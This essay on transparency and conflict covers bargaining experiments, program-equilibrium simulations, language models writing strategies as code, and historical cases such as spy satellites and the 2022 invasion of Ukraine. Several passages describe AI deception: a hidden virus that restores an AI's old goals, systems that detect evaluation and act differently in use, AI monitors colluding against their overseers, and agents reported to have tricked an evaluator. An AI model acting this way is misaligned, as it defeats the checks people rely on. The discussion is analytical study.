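An agent also has to understand the code it reads. The behaviour of a neural network depends on millions of numbers or more, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes as incomprehensible to other agents. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it will behave in a given way, such as never attacking first. People can still write programs that are easy to check, such as FairBot. Lin and colleagues have language models write strategies as ordinary code and interpret each other's code, but this gives each model an informed judgement rather than a proof.

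An opaque AI could design a more transparent successor. Clifton worries that this might take so much time and effort that a rival would gain a critical advantage. AIs might also be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another.

Even a complete proof of an AI's goals would not show why it has them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an AI may change its goals to influence others. It has reason to do so if others can at least partly see its goals, it cares how they treat it, and it expects the change to serve its present goals. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it would have no such reason.

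An AI that can modify itself could become averse to breaking promises, which would help it cooperate because others would trust it. It could also make itself a tougher opponent. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would hate to receive less than 80% could probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents would get nothing, even though each would be honest about what it wanted. Models of private information usually treat an agent's type as fixed before bargaining begins, but if agents can choose their types, making those types visible may encourage them to become more demanding.

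An AI could also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, but Miller and colleagues point out that blackmail is hard to distinguish from ordinary bargaining. The AI would need a rule for refusing the demand for $80 that still let it buy coffee from a barista who won't hand over the cup until paid.

A change of goals may also be a trick. An AI could adopt friendly goals but hide a virus near its code that would later restore the old ones. Until then, it would sincerely want to keep its new goals and might not remember planting the virus. Even a perfect lie detector would find no hostile intention, so an inspector would have to search for anything that could alter the AI's goals.

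Even a sincere change of goals may not last. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks. They ally by each adopting the goal of making both. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because under their shared goal the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips. The paperclip AI could have protected itself by ruling out any later change that would be bad for its original goal. But its ally would also want assurance that it could not easily go back to caring only about paperclips.

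## Laboratory evidence from people, programs and language models

The theory so far assumes that both sides calculate correctly and expect each other to do so. People often don't, and AI systems may not either. Experiments can show how people and AI systems behave. They also let a researcher change one cause of conflict while keeping the rest of the situation the same, which is almost never possible with historical cases.

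### A bargaining game with a coming shift in power

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) had anonymously paired students play for money in a game based on Fearon's model of preventive war. Player A offered player B a share of a prize worth one point. If B accepted, they divided the prize and might go on to another round with a new prize. If B refused, they fought, which meant that each paid 0.2 points and a lottery gave one of them the whole prize in that round and every later one. A had a 30% chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 70% chance from the second round on. Both players knew these numbers.

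Tingley varied only the chance that the game would continue after each round, which was 30% in one treatment and 70% in the other. B has more to fear from the shift in power when the game is likely to continue, because B will then probably have to bargain with a stronger A.

At 70%, fighting in the first round is worth 2.13 points to B on average. A can credibly offer at most 1.56 points, which combines the whole first-round prize with the small share A would have to concede later. B should therefore fight no matter what A offers. At 30%, fighting is worth only 0.8 points to B, and B should accept any first offer of at least 0.73.

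In Tingley's game, a longer future gives the declining player more reason to fight now. This is the opposite of the familiar result in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where players have more reason to cooperate if they are likely to meet again, because a player who is betrayed can retaliate.

Each treatment had 36 students, who played in sessions of 12. Every student bargained with each of the 11 others, then did so again. They received $10 for turning up and $1 for each point they earned in one of the two repetitions, chosen at random. Students earned an average of $17 in the shorter game and $24 in the longer one, for about an hour's work. The table shows how often B refused A's first offer in the second repetition, when the students had some experience.

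| | 30% chance of continuing | 70% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals if both players calculate correctly | 0% | 100% |
| Actual refusals, all offers | 51% | 63% |
| Actual refusals, offers of at least half | 45% | 61% |

The students fought more when the future was longer, as the theory predicts, but the difference was far smaller than predicted. Across all offers, chance alone would produce a difference this large in the predicted direction about 8% of the time. The evidence is stronger for generous offers of 0.7 or more, where the two treatments should differ most. Chance alone would produce the difference seen there less than 1% of the time.

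### Fights that a better offer would have prevented

Half of the first offers failed even in the shorter game, where A could have avoided a fight by offering enough. One reason is that A players offered too little. Their offers averaged 0.63, well below the 0.73 that B should have required, though up from 0.56 in the first repetition. These low offers hurt the A players themselves, because an A player whose offer of 0.8 was accepted could expect 0.56 points in total, compared with 0.23 from a fight.

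Every player knew the odds and the costs. But A did not know the least that this particular B would accept, so A could not tell a student who would settle for 0.6 from one who would hold out for 0.8. Some private information about resolve therefore probably remained in an experiment designed to have none. If A could have seen B's minimum, A could have avoided many of these fights.

In the longer game, by contrast, 37% of B players accepted offers they should have refused under the theory. Accepting 0.8 in the first round was worth about 1.36 points to B if A later bargained as hard as possible, compared with 2.13 for fighting. These students may have miscalculated, disliked the gamble, or expected A to stay generous after becoming stronger. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but the last would mean that some people trust an unenforced promise.

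The commitment problem may explain only part of the 12-point difference, because the loss from fighting is also smaller relative to what is at stake in a longer game. The two players together lose 0.4 points in a fight, which is 28% of the total they could expect to share in the shorter game but only 12% in the longer one. Students may have been more willing to fight for that reason alone. Tingley did not run a treatment in which power stayed the same. A long game with constant odds would show how much the smaller relative loss matters.

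Other experiments found similar results. Tingley notes that McBride and Skaperdas, working independently with a different model, also found that a longer future led to more wasteful outcomes. *The Political Coase Theorem* (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014) tested the idea that people who can bargain freely will agree on efficient policies however power is distributed among them. It found that commitment problems matter in this setting too, broadly as theory predicts.

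### How far students can stand for states

Tingley calls it an open question whether results from students carry over to political leaders. The stakes were tiny. A fight cost each player 20 cents, and in the shorter game a B player who accepted 0.7 instead of fighting gave up an average of about 3 cents. Many players who refused may therefore have had little preference either way. Tingley also left war and territory out of the instructions so that students would respond to the incentives. This makes the test of the model cleaner but removes the fear, anger and national pride that a real crisis would involve.

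Practice may be a bigger difference between the students and governments. The gap between the treatments was larger in the second repetition, after each student had faced 11 opponents. A government has analysts to do the arithmetic, but it may face only one decision about preventive war in a generation, so it can't learn from repeated attempts against similar rivals.

The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size, and 63% is not a reliable estimate of how often declining states attack. But the experiment supports Powell's claim that people will fight over a shift in power that both sides can foresee, and it suggests that they will also fight in many cases where his theory predicts peace.

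### Eight programs in a simulated population

Programs allow a cleaner test than people because the researcher knows exactly how each program chooses. Duclaux and colleagues studied eight programs in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and none if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other loses 1. The table gives each program's rule and how it performed in a simulation with full transparency. FairBot and CUPOD are the proof-based programs described earlier.

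| Program | When it cooperates | Populations in which it survived, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always | 962 |
| DefectBot | Never | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | If the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot | 985 |
| DBot | If the opponent would defect against DefectBot | 0 |
| OBot | If the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 0 |
| EBot | If the opponent would defect against DefectBot but cooperate with a friendlier program | 0 |
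| FairBot | If it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it | 1,000 |
| CUPOD | Unless it can prove that the opponent will defect against it | 0 |

The simulation imitates natural selection. It starts with a random mixture of the eight programs, which then meet in random pairs. A program's share of the population grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. For example, in a population that is half FairBot and half DefectBot, FairBot earns 2 against another FairBot and 0 against DefectBot, an average of 1. DefectBot earns 0 against both, so FairBot spreads.

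All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation. Most contained a mixture of CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and FairBot, which earn the same because they all cooperate with each other. However, DefectBot could invade a population of CooperateBots, and OBot could invade a population of TitForTatBots, while no program in the set can outscore FairBot in a population of FairBots.

Universal defection was still an equilibrium, but none of the simulated populations ended there. That result depended a little on which programs took part. Duclaux and colleagues added two "troll" programs, each of which cooperates with every program except one. The troll that defects against FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage. With both trolls present, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation.

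Duclaux and colleagues got these results by proving what each pair of programs would do, not by observing software run. They used a computer to check the proofs.

### How much the programs had to know

Duclaux and colleagues also tested programs with only partial information. Instead of the opponent's code, each program received a list showing how likely the opponent was to be each of the eight programs. When the view is blurred, some of the probability goes to programs that resemble the real opponent. For instance, DefectBot and OBot behave differently towards only one of the eight programs, so a blurred view of one will often look like the other.

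They measured resemblance in two ways, by how differently two programs behave and by how many edits it would take to turn one program's code into the other's. Transparency is the average share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the view removes. It equals 1 − H/3, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits and 3 bits is the uncertainty among eight equally likely programs. At 50% transparency, a program is about as uncertain as if it had narrowed the opponent down to three equally likely candidates.

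A program that is unsure which opponent it faces first works out what it would do against each possible one. It then cooperates if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with is high enough. FairBot would cooperate with three of the eight programs, so with no information about its opponent, it puts this probability at 37.5%. If it requires at least 50%, it defects.

The next table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

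| Probability a program requires before cooperating | Transparency needed if resemblance means similar behaviour | Transparency needed if resemblance means similar code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 7% |
| 60% | 29% | 20% |
| 70% | 44% | 37% |
| 80% | 48% | 57% |
| 90% | 66% | 79% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Above these thresholds, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. Below them, populations ended in universal defection, except in three narrow ranges where they kept cycling and cooperated about 20% of the time.

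With views based on behaviour, 10% transparency produced no cooperation at any of the six levels of caution in the table. Populations cooperated fully at four of the six levels with 50% transparency, and at all six with 100%. With views based on code, the corresponding numbers were one, three and six.

The change at each threshold was abrupt. Among programs that required a probability of 80%, raising transparency from 47% to 48% turned universal defection into universal cooperation. The design may exaggerate this, because all the programs in a simulation were equally cautious, and a mixed population might change more gradually. Even so, a modest improvement in transparency could have no effect if it stays below the level that cautious rivals require.

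More transparency may not always help, even in this setting. The results for two of the pairings depend on an unsolved problem in logic about how long certain proofs have to be. The table is based on one possible answer. If the other is correct, populations still cooperate fully at high transparency, but some cautious programs can also sustain cooperation at low transparency and lose it over an intermediate range. Two rivals who gradually became more transparent could therefore go through a stage where their cooperation collapsed.

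### Changes the other side cannot see

What the information is about also matters. Duclaux and colleagues prove that transparency changes nothing if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. The only stable outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma is then mutual defection, as it would be without transparency.

Suppose the eight programs came in four pairs, and the two programs in each pair always made opposite choices. A player that could identify the opponent's pair, but not which of the two programs it faced, would have removed 67% of its uncertainty, which is more than enough for cooperation in most rows of the table. But it would have learned nothing about whether the opponent would cooperate, so neither player would have a reason to cooperate.

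Duclaux and colleagues apply this to tests of AI systems. An inspector who can only test a system on a set of inputs learns nothing about how it behaves on other inputs, so a developer could supply a system that passes every test and behaves differently in use. Testing deters this only if the system can't distinguish a test from real use, but some AI models can recognise when someone is evaluating them.

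### When cooperation is collusion

Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation between AIs mainly as a danger. Developers have AI systems check one another's work, and this fails if the systems protect each other. Two systems are in a Prisoner's Dilemma if each would gain by reporting the other's misbehaviour, but both would do better if neither reported than if both did. Cooperation then means that neither reports, which is collusion against the people who rely on the checks.

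According to reports on incidents in 2026 involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for the others. A developer who wants AI systems to police each other might therefore want to limit what those systems can learn about each other.

The same conflict could arise between states. If two governments let AI systems negotiate for them, mutual transparency might stop the systems from starting a war that neither government wants, but it might also help the systems reach a bargain that suits them and harms both governments. Fewer fights between the AIs would be good evidence of success only if the AIs' goals matched those of the people they represent.

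### Language models that write their own strategies

Duclaux and colleagues chose the eight programs themselves, and every fully cooperative equilibrium included FairBot. Agents that had to write their own programs might never come up with anything like it.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) let language models write the programs. They first tested whether models could understand strategies written as code. They collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing program names, and 84% of the time when they replaced almost every name in the code with a random string. Models were less accurate on programs that make random choices.

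In the main experiment, both players were agents based on Kimi K2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. They played ten matches in a row, each with ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Before each match, an agent could read the program its opponent had used in the previous match. It then wrote a private plan and turned the plan into a new program, which could also read the opponent's current code during the match. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the series ten times for each pairing.

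They also used a harder game, in which two players move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points. A cooperative player takes only coins of their own colour.

There were three types of agent. The first was told only to maximise its score. The second was told to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent. The third was invited to mislead the opponent wherever that helped, and was reminded that the opponent would later see its code.

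All three types generally scored best against cooperative agents. The other types exploited the cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report the points scored and the kinds of strategy used in these matches, but not an overall rate of cooperation.

To identify the strategies, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, read each agent's code and private plan. Only agents instructed to deceive used feints, meaning programs designed mainly to mislead, at all often. Agents aiming only for a high score mixed defensive measures with attempts to exploit weaknesses. This is mildly encouraging, since the agents mostly deceived only when told to. But because GPT-4o could see the plans, it may have counted some programs as feints because the agents meant to deceive, whether or not the code would have fooled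 anyone.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then put the three types through the same kind of simulated selection as Duclaux and colleagues. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mixture. In the coin game, the agents that simply maximised their score drove out the other two types. Making code visible to every agent therefore did not reliably favour cooperation.

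### A private plan and its public code

One deceptive agent in the coin game left a particularly clear record of its intentions. It privately planned to predict the opponent's reply to each possible move and choose the move with the best result. It meant to hide this with misleading comments and a decoy function that looked like a much simpler rule.

The program the agent submitted contained no comments, which the coding instructions had ruled out, and no decoy function. Anyone who read it carefully could see that it calculated the opponent's reply before each move. The program didn't reveal the agent's intention to deceive, but an opponent that understood its decision rule could predict the agent's moves without knowing its motives.

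A more skilful deceiver might have done better. In the reading test, the best models misjudged about one program in eight, even though nobody had written those programs to fool them. Models have become much better at programming since 2025, so current ones can probably both read strategies more accurately and write more convincing decoys. It isn't obvious which improvement matters more.

The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when they relied mainly on the opponent's earlier moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat. The agents still took each other's programs into account between matches. GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the later strategies as unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

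An opponent's previous program shows what the opponent was willing to do in the last match, but the opponent can write a different one for the next. A hostile agent could therefore build trust with a friendly program and then replace it. Only a program that checked the opponent's current code could catch the switch before the first move.

A smaller experiment tested whether models could make cooperation between similar programs less fragile. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked pairs of agents based on another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with opponents whose code resembles their own. The agents wrote their programs separately, without coordinating. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, they cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, both cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

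This is much better than the copy-checking program would achieve with separately written code. But the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat when the code was hard to interpret, so two programs that followed this advice and ignored each other's code would have cooperated too.

Lin and colleagues developed a related method at about the same time, in which the two sides take turns rewriting their programs. On each turn, a model responds to the opponent's current program and improves its own using the resulting score and automatic checks for coding errors. This worked in several coordination games and in a game where agents gather food together. These results show that models can use each other's code to coordinate. They are weaker evidence about conflict, because players in these games gain little or nothing by betraying each other.

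### Seeing and being bound

The most useful experiment on whether transparency prevents conflict would change what players can see without changing what binds them, and then do the reverse. The experiments by Tingley, Duclaux and colleagues, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner each cover only part of this.

| Experiment | What players could see | What bound them | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
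| Tingley | The odds, the costs and the chance of another round | Nothing | How long the game was likely to last |
| Duclaux and colleagues | Anything from nothing to the opponent's exact program | Their own program | How much they could see, and how cautious they were |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | The opponent's code | Their own program, for one match at a time | The agents' instructions and the game |

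Duclaux and colleagues isolate the effect of transparency on players who cannot replace their programs. Without transparency, these programs defect, so commitment alone is not enough for cooperation in this game. Adding transparency makes cooperation possible. They did not study players who can see everything but can replace their programs afterwards. Theory predicts that those players would defect.

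Tingley's students were in a similar position to those players. They could see the coming shift in power, but A could not make a binding promise to be generous after it. Tingley could have tested whether this mattered by letting A make a promise that the computer would enforce. In the longer game, getting 64% in every round would be worth as much to B as fighting, and would leave A with 1.2 points on average, compared with 0.8 from a fight. If B players still refused about 63% of the time when A made a binding offer of slightly more than 64%, the commitment problem could not be the main reason they fought.

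A fuller test would vary both private information and the ability to commit in the same experiment. Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* does this with people, treating the two as separate conditions.

Researchers could do the same with language models by running four versions of one game, varying whether the models' programs can read each other and whether each model can replace its program after the other has read it. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, theory predicts that cooperation is stable only when the programs can read each other and neither model can replace its program. The game would have to be one-off because two tit-for-tat programs can cooperate over ten rounds without reading each other's code.

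## Historical evidence: spy satellites and wars that were seen coming

Researchers can't randomly choose which governments get to see their rivals' forces. But some countries have owned reconnaissance satellites since the 1960s and most have not, so researchers can compare how often the two groups get into serious conflicts.

### Fewer large attacks

In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) studied pairs of countries from 1950 to 2010, treating one country in each pair as a potential aggressor and the other as a potential target. They looked at militarised disputes, which are confrontations in which a government threatens or uses force. Disputes with many casualties were significantly less likely if either country had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was especially strong if both did. "Significantly" here means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. It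 doesn't measure how many attacks satellites prevented.

In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the two researchers say that the result holds after they account for national power, distance, alliances and ongoing rivalries. They think satellites help because a large invasion requires an army to move troops and supplies towards a border, where a satellite can photograph them. An attacker who knows this can't count on surprise, so diplomacy becomes more attractive. The target has less reason to strike first out of fear, because it expects some warning. Satellites also keep working when everyone knows about them, unlike a human spy, who becomes useless once identified.

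Satellites can make peace more stable mainly by exposing preparations for an attack, even if they don't show anyone's intentions. A government that gives up on a surprise attack may want its neighbour's territory as much as ever, but it has less to gain by attacking first. Powell treats the advantage of attacking first as a commitment problem.

Spy satellites can also help an attacker find targets. Early and Gartzke argue that both sides know about this advantage, so it usually leads to concessions instead of war. If they are right, some of the peace consists of weaker countries giving way to stronger ones that can observe them.

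Satellites should be best at preventing attacks that are too large to hide. Russia took Crimea in 2014 using soldiers without insignia, the "little green men". Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority, a political science publication, in January 2022 that this worked at first because it surprised Ukraine and gave other countries an excuse to look away. Their statistical result is about high-casualty disputes, and there is less reason to expect satellites to prevent minor ones. An aggressor that can no longer hide an invasion might turn to smaller or more covert attacks, making large disputes rarer and small ones more common.

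### Whether satellites deserve the credit

Countries with spy satellites have other qualities that discourage attackers. They are mostly rich and powerful, and most of the early owners also had nuclear weapons. Controlling for power and alliances only partly accounts for these differences, because standard measures of national power count things like soldiers, steel production and population, which are a poor guide to the quality of an army.

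The aggressor's satellites also seem to matter, which is a little suspicious. If satellites kept the peace only by warning the target, they should make little difference when only the potential aggressor has them. Early and Gartzke can explain this, since a country that can watch its rival is less afraid of a surprise attack and has more leverage in negotiations. But the same pattern would appear if countries with satellites simply had other reasons to avoid large wars.

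Commercial satellite imagery offers a better test, because a country doesn't need a space programme to buy it. Early and Gartzke ran what they call a limited test and found some evidence that commercial imagery also reduces the risk of aggression. The imagery became widely available only around 2000, so their data cover about a decade of its use. Countries also gained access at roughly the same time, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the imagery from other changes after 2000.

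The early Cold War shows in more detail how satellites might calm a rivalry. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) reports that the United States knew so little about the Soviet Union after 1945 that its newest maps of some regions dated from Tsarist times. The United States sent agents, but the KGB caught most of them. It then sent 516 balloons carrying cameras and got useful photographs from 34. Analysts relied on guesswork and often guessed too high, for example about the number of Soviet long-range bombers. Some American commanders, including Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command, urged the president to consider striking before the Soviet Union grew stronger.

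Satellites replaced many of these guesses with counts. President Lyndon Johnson said that space photography alone was worth ten times the cost of the whole space programme, because "tonight we know how many missiles the enemy has". This transparency about capabilities corrected an error that had made preventive war more attractive.

In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military sites and allow each other to fly over them. Khrushchev refused, partly because Soviet spies already had good access to the United States, so he had less to gain. Two years later, the first Soviet satellite, Sputnik, passed over the United States without permission. This set a precedent that also protected American spy satellites, so both countries ended up with a form of mutual transparency despite Khrushchev's refusal.

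Muszyński-Sulima credits the satellites with easing tension and preparing the way for détente. His evidence is mainly American because most of the relevant Russian archives are still closed. The United States had also refrained from attacking in the 1950s, when it knew least, so something else, plausibly the destructiveness of nuclear weapons, was already holding it back.

### Two wars and what they can prove

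Britain's war with Germany in 1939 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 both began after the aggressor's aims had become clearer, so studying them can help explain why exposure fails to prevent war. Either could disprove the claim that countries never fight once they understand each other, and both can help identify which kinds of ignorance mattered.

Wars that went ahead despite being exposed can't show how often exposure prevents war. Suppose ten governments plan attacks, a rival exposes all ten, and eight back down. A historian who studied only wars would find just the two attacks that went ahead, and might conclude that exposure never works. Evidence of the other eight might be hidden in secret archives. Hitler and Putin also had unusually large ambitions, so we may learn little from their decisions about how a more cautious government would react.

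### Britain learns what Hitler wants

British leaders were unsure in 1938 how much Hitler wanted. Shortly after Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan, the most senior official at the Foreign Office, thought that taking Austria and the German-speaking Sudetenland might be only the first step in an expansion eastwards, but he warned against rushing to conclusions. Britain and France made increasingly large concessions, including the Sudetenland, hoping to satisfy Hitler.

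Bargaining theorists call this screening. A country with modest aims settles after a small concession, and one with larger aims reveals them by demanding more. If private information had been the only obstacle, Britain would have been willing to make the concessions needed for peace once it knew what they were. War would have come only if Britain had mistakenly offered too little.

Powell argues instead that Britain fought because it had learned what Hitler wanted. After Hitler occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Britain became increasingly confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

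Learning Hitler's aims sooner might still have helped. In November 1937, he told a small meeting that Germany needed more living space in Europe and that Britain and France would oppose its expansion. If the British government had seen his adjutant's notes, it might have stopped making concessions 16 months earlier than it did. This could have led to an earlier war or to an alliance strong enough to make Hitler wait, but probably not to a lasting settlement.

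### What Germany did not know about Britain

The rival explanation is that Hitler misjudged British resolve. Britain had given way over Czechoslovakia, so he had some reason to expect it to do the same over Poland. In May 1939, he told his commanders that Germany had to isolate Poland and avoid a simultaneous war with the West. On 22 August, he said Britain and France would probably stay out.

On the afternoon of 25 August, Hitler ordered the invasion of Poland for the next day. He cancelled the order less than four hours later, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. He told Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, that the delay was temporary and would let him see whether he could keep Britain out. On 31 August, according to the army's chief of staff, he still expected Britain and France not to strike. Germany invaded Poland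 the following day.

A formal British commitment therefore delayed Hitler's attack, but only by six days. Powell accepts that better knowledge of British resolve could have changed the timing by much more. He doubts that Hitler would have pressed Poland in the spring of 1939 if he had known that Britain would fight. It is less clear whether knowing this would have stopped him in late August, though the historian Gerhard Weinberg believes that he would have attacked anyway.

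Powell is more confident that war with Britain would have come eventually. Hitler expected Germany's relative strength to peak between 1943 and 1945 and was determined to secure living space by then. After France fell in June 1940, he tried again to persuade Britain to accept his aims in the East. He ordered an air offensive and prepared an invasion because Britain refused.

The events of 1940 are weaker evidence than Powell suggests. Germany had just defeated France, and attacking Britain was much less risky than starting a war against both countries would have seemed in 1938. Hitler's willingness to continue a war that was going well does not prove that he would have started one against opponents he knew to be determined. But a leader who expects his advantage to peak within a few years has a reason to fight before it passes, so even perfect knowledge of British resolve might have delayed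 war by only a few years.

### A visible army and a disputed purpose

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States had a far clearer picture of the plan than Britain had of Hitler's in 1939. The first three rows of the table below are based on *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a study published by the US Army War College. The last two are based on *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence* (Huminski, 2023).

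| When | What the United States learned or disclosed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | More Russian troops were gathering near Ukraine | After a summit with Russia in June, the White House thought it had defused the crisis |
| September and October 2021 | Russia held an unusually large exercise. Intercepts, human sources and satellite images then pointed to a winter invasion on several fronts | British intelligence agreed, but some US officials still suspected intimidation |
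| 30–31 October 2021 | President Biden told four European leaders some of what the United States knew | Only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible |
| December 2021 | An official described plans for an offensive with about 175,000 troops as soon as early 2022 | Many allies remained doubtful |
| Early 2022 | Officials said that Russia planned to use a faked video as a pretext for war | Russia may have dropped the plan, but invaded on 24 February |

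LRT's *‘Only Brits and Balts were onboard’* (2022), a summary of a Washington Post investigation, reported that only Britain and the Baltic states heeded the warnings of full-scale war. The others could also see the troops, because commercial satellite images of the build-up were widely available. Putin did not deny that the troops were there, only that they were preparing to invade. As Early and Gartzke wrote in January 2022, satellites are good for answering "what" questions about international affairs but not "why" questions.

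Russia was also using the threat of invasion to make demands of NATO. A government that was bluffing would have sent troops to the border too, so photographs of them could not show whether Russia intended to invade.

The best evidence of Russia's intentions came from intercepts and human sources, which the United States risked losing if it revealed them, so it gave many European allies its conclusions without the raw intelligence. France and Germany had less access of their own to Russian secrets, and they remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. A trusted AI intermediary of the kind Forethought describes might have helped by checking the raw reports for the allies without exposing the sources.

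Some of those who doubted the warnings assumed that Russia would act sensibly. French military intelligence thought that conquering Ukraine would do Russia so much harm that it would choose another option. It was right about the harm, but Russia invaded anyway. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also thought for a long time that the threats were a bluff. In December 2021, American officials were still saying that Putin had not made a final decision. For part of this period, Russia may have had a detailed plan but no settled intention for anyone to discover.

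### Why exposure did not stop the invasion

Early and Gartzke had suggested in January that Putin might hesitate because an invasion without surprise would have to be very large. After the invasion, they wrote on the research news site 360info that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails, just as some criminals ignore security cameras. This is a fair defence of a statistical claim, but exposure clearly did not remove every cause of this war.

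There is strong evidence that Russia misjudged Ukrainian resistance. In October 2021, Biden's advisers told him that the invading forces were expected to take Kyiv within days, after which Russia would install a friendly government. When Russia invaded, Ukraine's army stopped the advance on Kyiv, and Russia withdrew from the north and concentrated on the south-east.

Such a mistake can prevent a deal, as it did in the earlier example where A didn't know about B's new weapon. Russia probably underestimated both its opponent and the cost of the war. With accurate estimates, it might have preferred a settlement.

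It isn't clear who could have corrected Russia's mistake. Russia had many informers inside the Ukrainian state, and American analysts, who had excellent intelligence on the invasion plan, also expected Kyiv to fall quickly. Satellite images could not show how willing Ukrainians were to fight. Huminski does cite reports of intercepted messages in which Russian officials worried that an invasion would bring greater losses than Putin realised, but these doubts either did not reach him or did not persuade him. The case fits well with Fearon's suspicion that poor reasoning causes more misjudgements of strength than secrets do.

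Putin may also have misjudged the West. In *Appeasement*, Plokhy (2025) compares Western policy towards Russia with British and French policy towards Hitler. He notes that Western governments did little beyond condemning the annexation of Crimea until the fighting spread to eastern Ukraine and Russian fire brought down a civilian airliner. A leader who remembered this could reasonably have doubted the American warnings of severe consequences in 2021. This resembles the argument that Britain's retreat over Czechoslovakia misled Hitler about Poland.

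Fear of a future shift in power is another possible cause. At its Bucharest summit in 2008, NATO declared that Ukraine and Georgia would become members, but it gave them no date and no protection in the meantime. Putin had warned that he would see a powerful military bloc on Russia's borders as a direct threat. Four months after the summit, Russia went to war with Georgia. Plokhy blames the West for leaving the two countries exposed, but his account also fits a preventive war, because Russia had a reason to act before they joined NATO.

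If this was the main cause, greater openness about NATO's plans would not have helped much. Even if NATO had shown that it did not intend to admit Ukraine soon, Russia could still have feared that it would later. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said before the invasion that a guarantee against NATO's eastward expansion was "the key to everything". Responsible Statecraft (2022), a magazine that favours military restraint, criticised the Biden administration's efforts to avert the war. NATO never offered the guarantee, so nobody knows whether Russia would have accepted it or trusted later American presidents to keep it.

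The timing is a problem for this explanation. Ukrainian membership was not close in 2022. NATO had been reluctant to admit countries with unresolved territorial disputes, and Russia had created one in Ukraine by seizing Crimea. Ukraine was becoming stronger in other ways. Jones describes how the CIA had trained Ukrainian intelligence officers and built 12 secret bases near the Russian border since 2014. But Ukraine was probably not gaining strength fast enough to meet Powell's condition for preventive war.

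Or perhaps Putin wanted something that no settlement could give him. In July 2021, he published an essay arguing that Ukrainians belonged to a single Russian nation. When the invasion began, he announced that he would "demilitarize and denazify" Ukraine. Huminski thinks Western governments could have done little to dissuade him, short of Ukraine capitulating.

Large aims do not by themselves rule out a bargain. In Fearon's model, even a state that wants everything will accept less if it knows that its losses from fighting would be heavy enough. Russia's retreat from Kyiv suggests that it did adjust its immediate goals in response to losses. But its demand for demilitarisation also made a bargain harder, because a disarmed Ukraine could not have resisted whatever Russia demanded next. Finland had the same reason to refuse when Stalin asked for its islands.

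Misjudgement is the best-supported explanation for why Putin thought the invasion was worth attempting. His aims explain why Ukraine could not easily have satisfied him with concessions, and fear of a stronger Ukraine may have made him less willing to wait. Better information could have corrected only the misjudgement. The American disclosures mostly gave Ukraine and its allies information about Russia, but Russia's most damaging error was misjudging Ukraine.

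### What the warnings achieved

Huminski argues that the disclosures were meant mainly to persuade allies and secondarily to deter Russia. They did not convince most allies before the invasion, but he thinks they helped allies respond faster once it began. The invasion would probably have united NATO anyway, so the warnings mattered mostly because they saved time. Ukraine and its allies also used that time to prepare. Responsible Statecraft, though critical of American diplomacy, accepts that Russia's attempt to seize Kyiv might otherwise have been far more successful.

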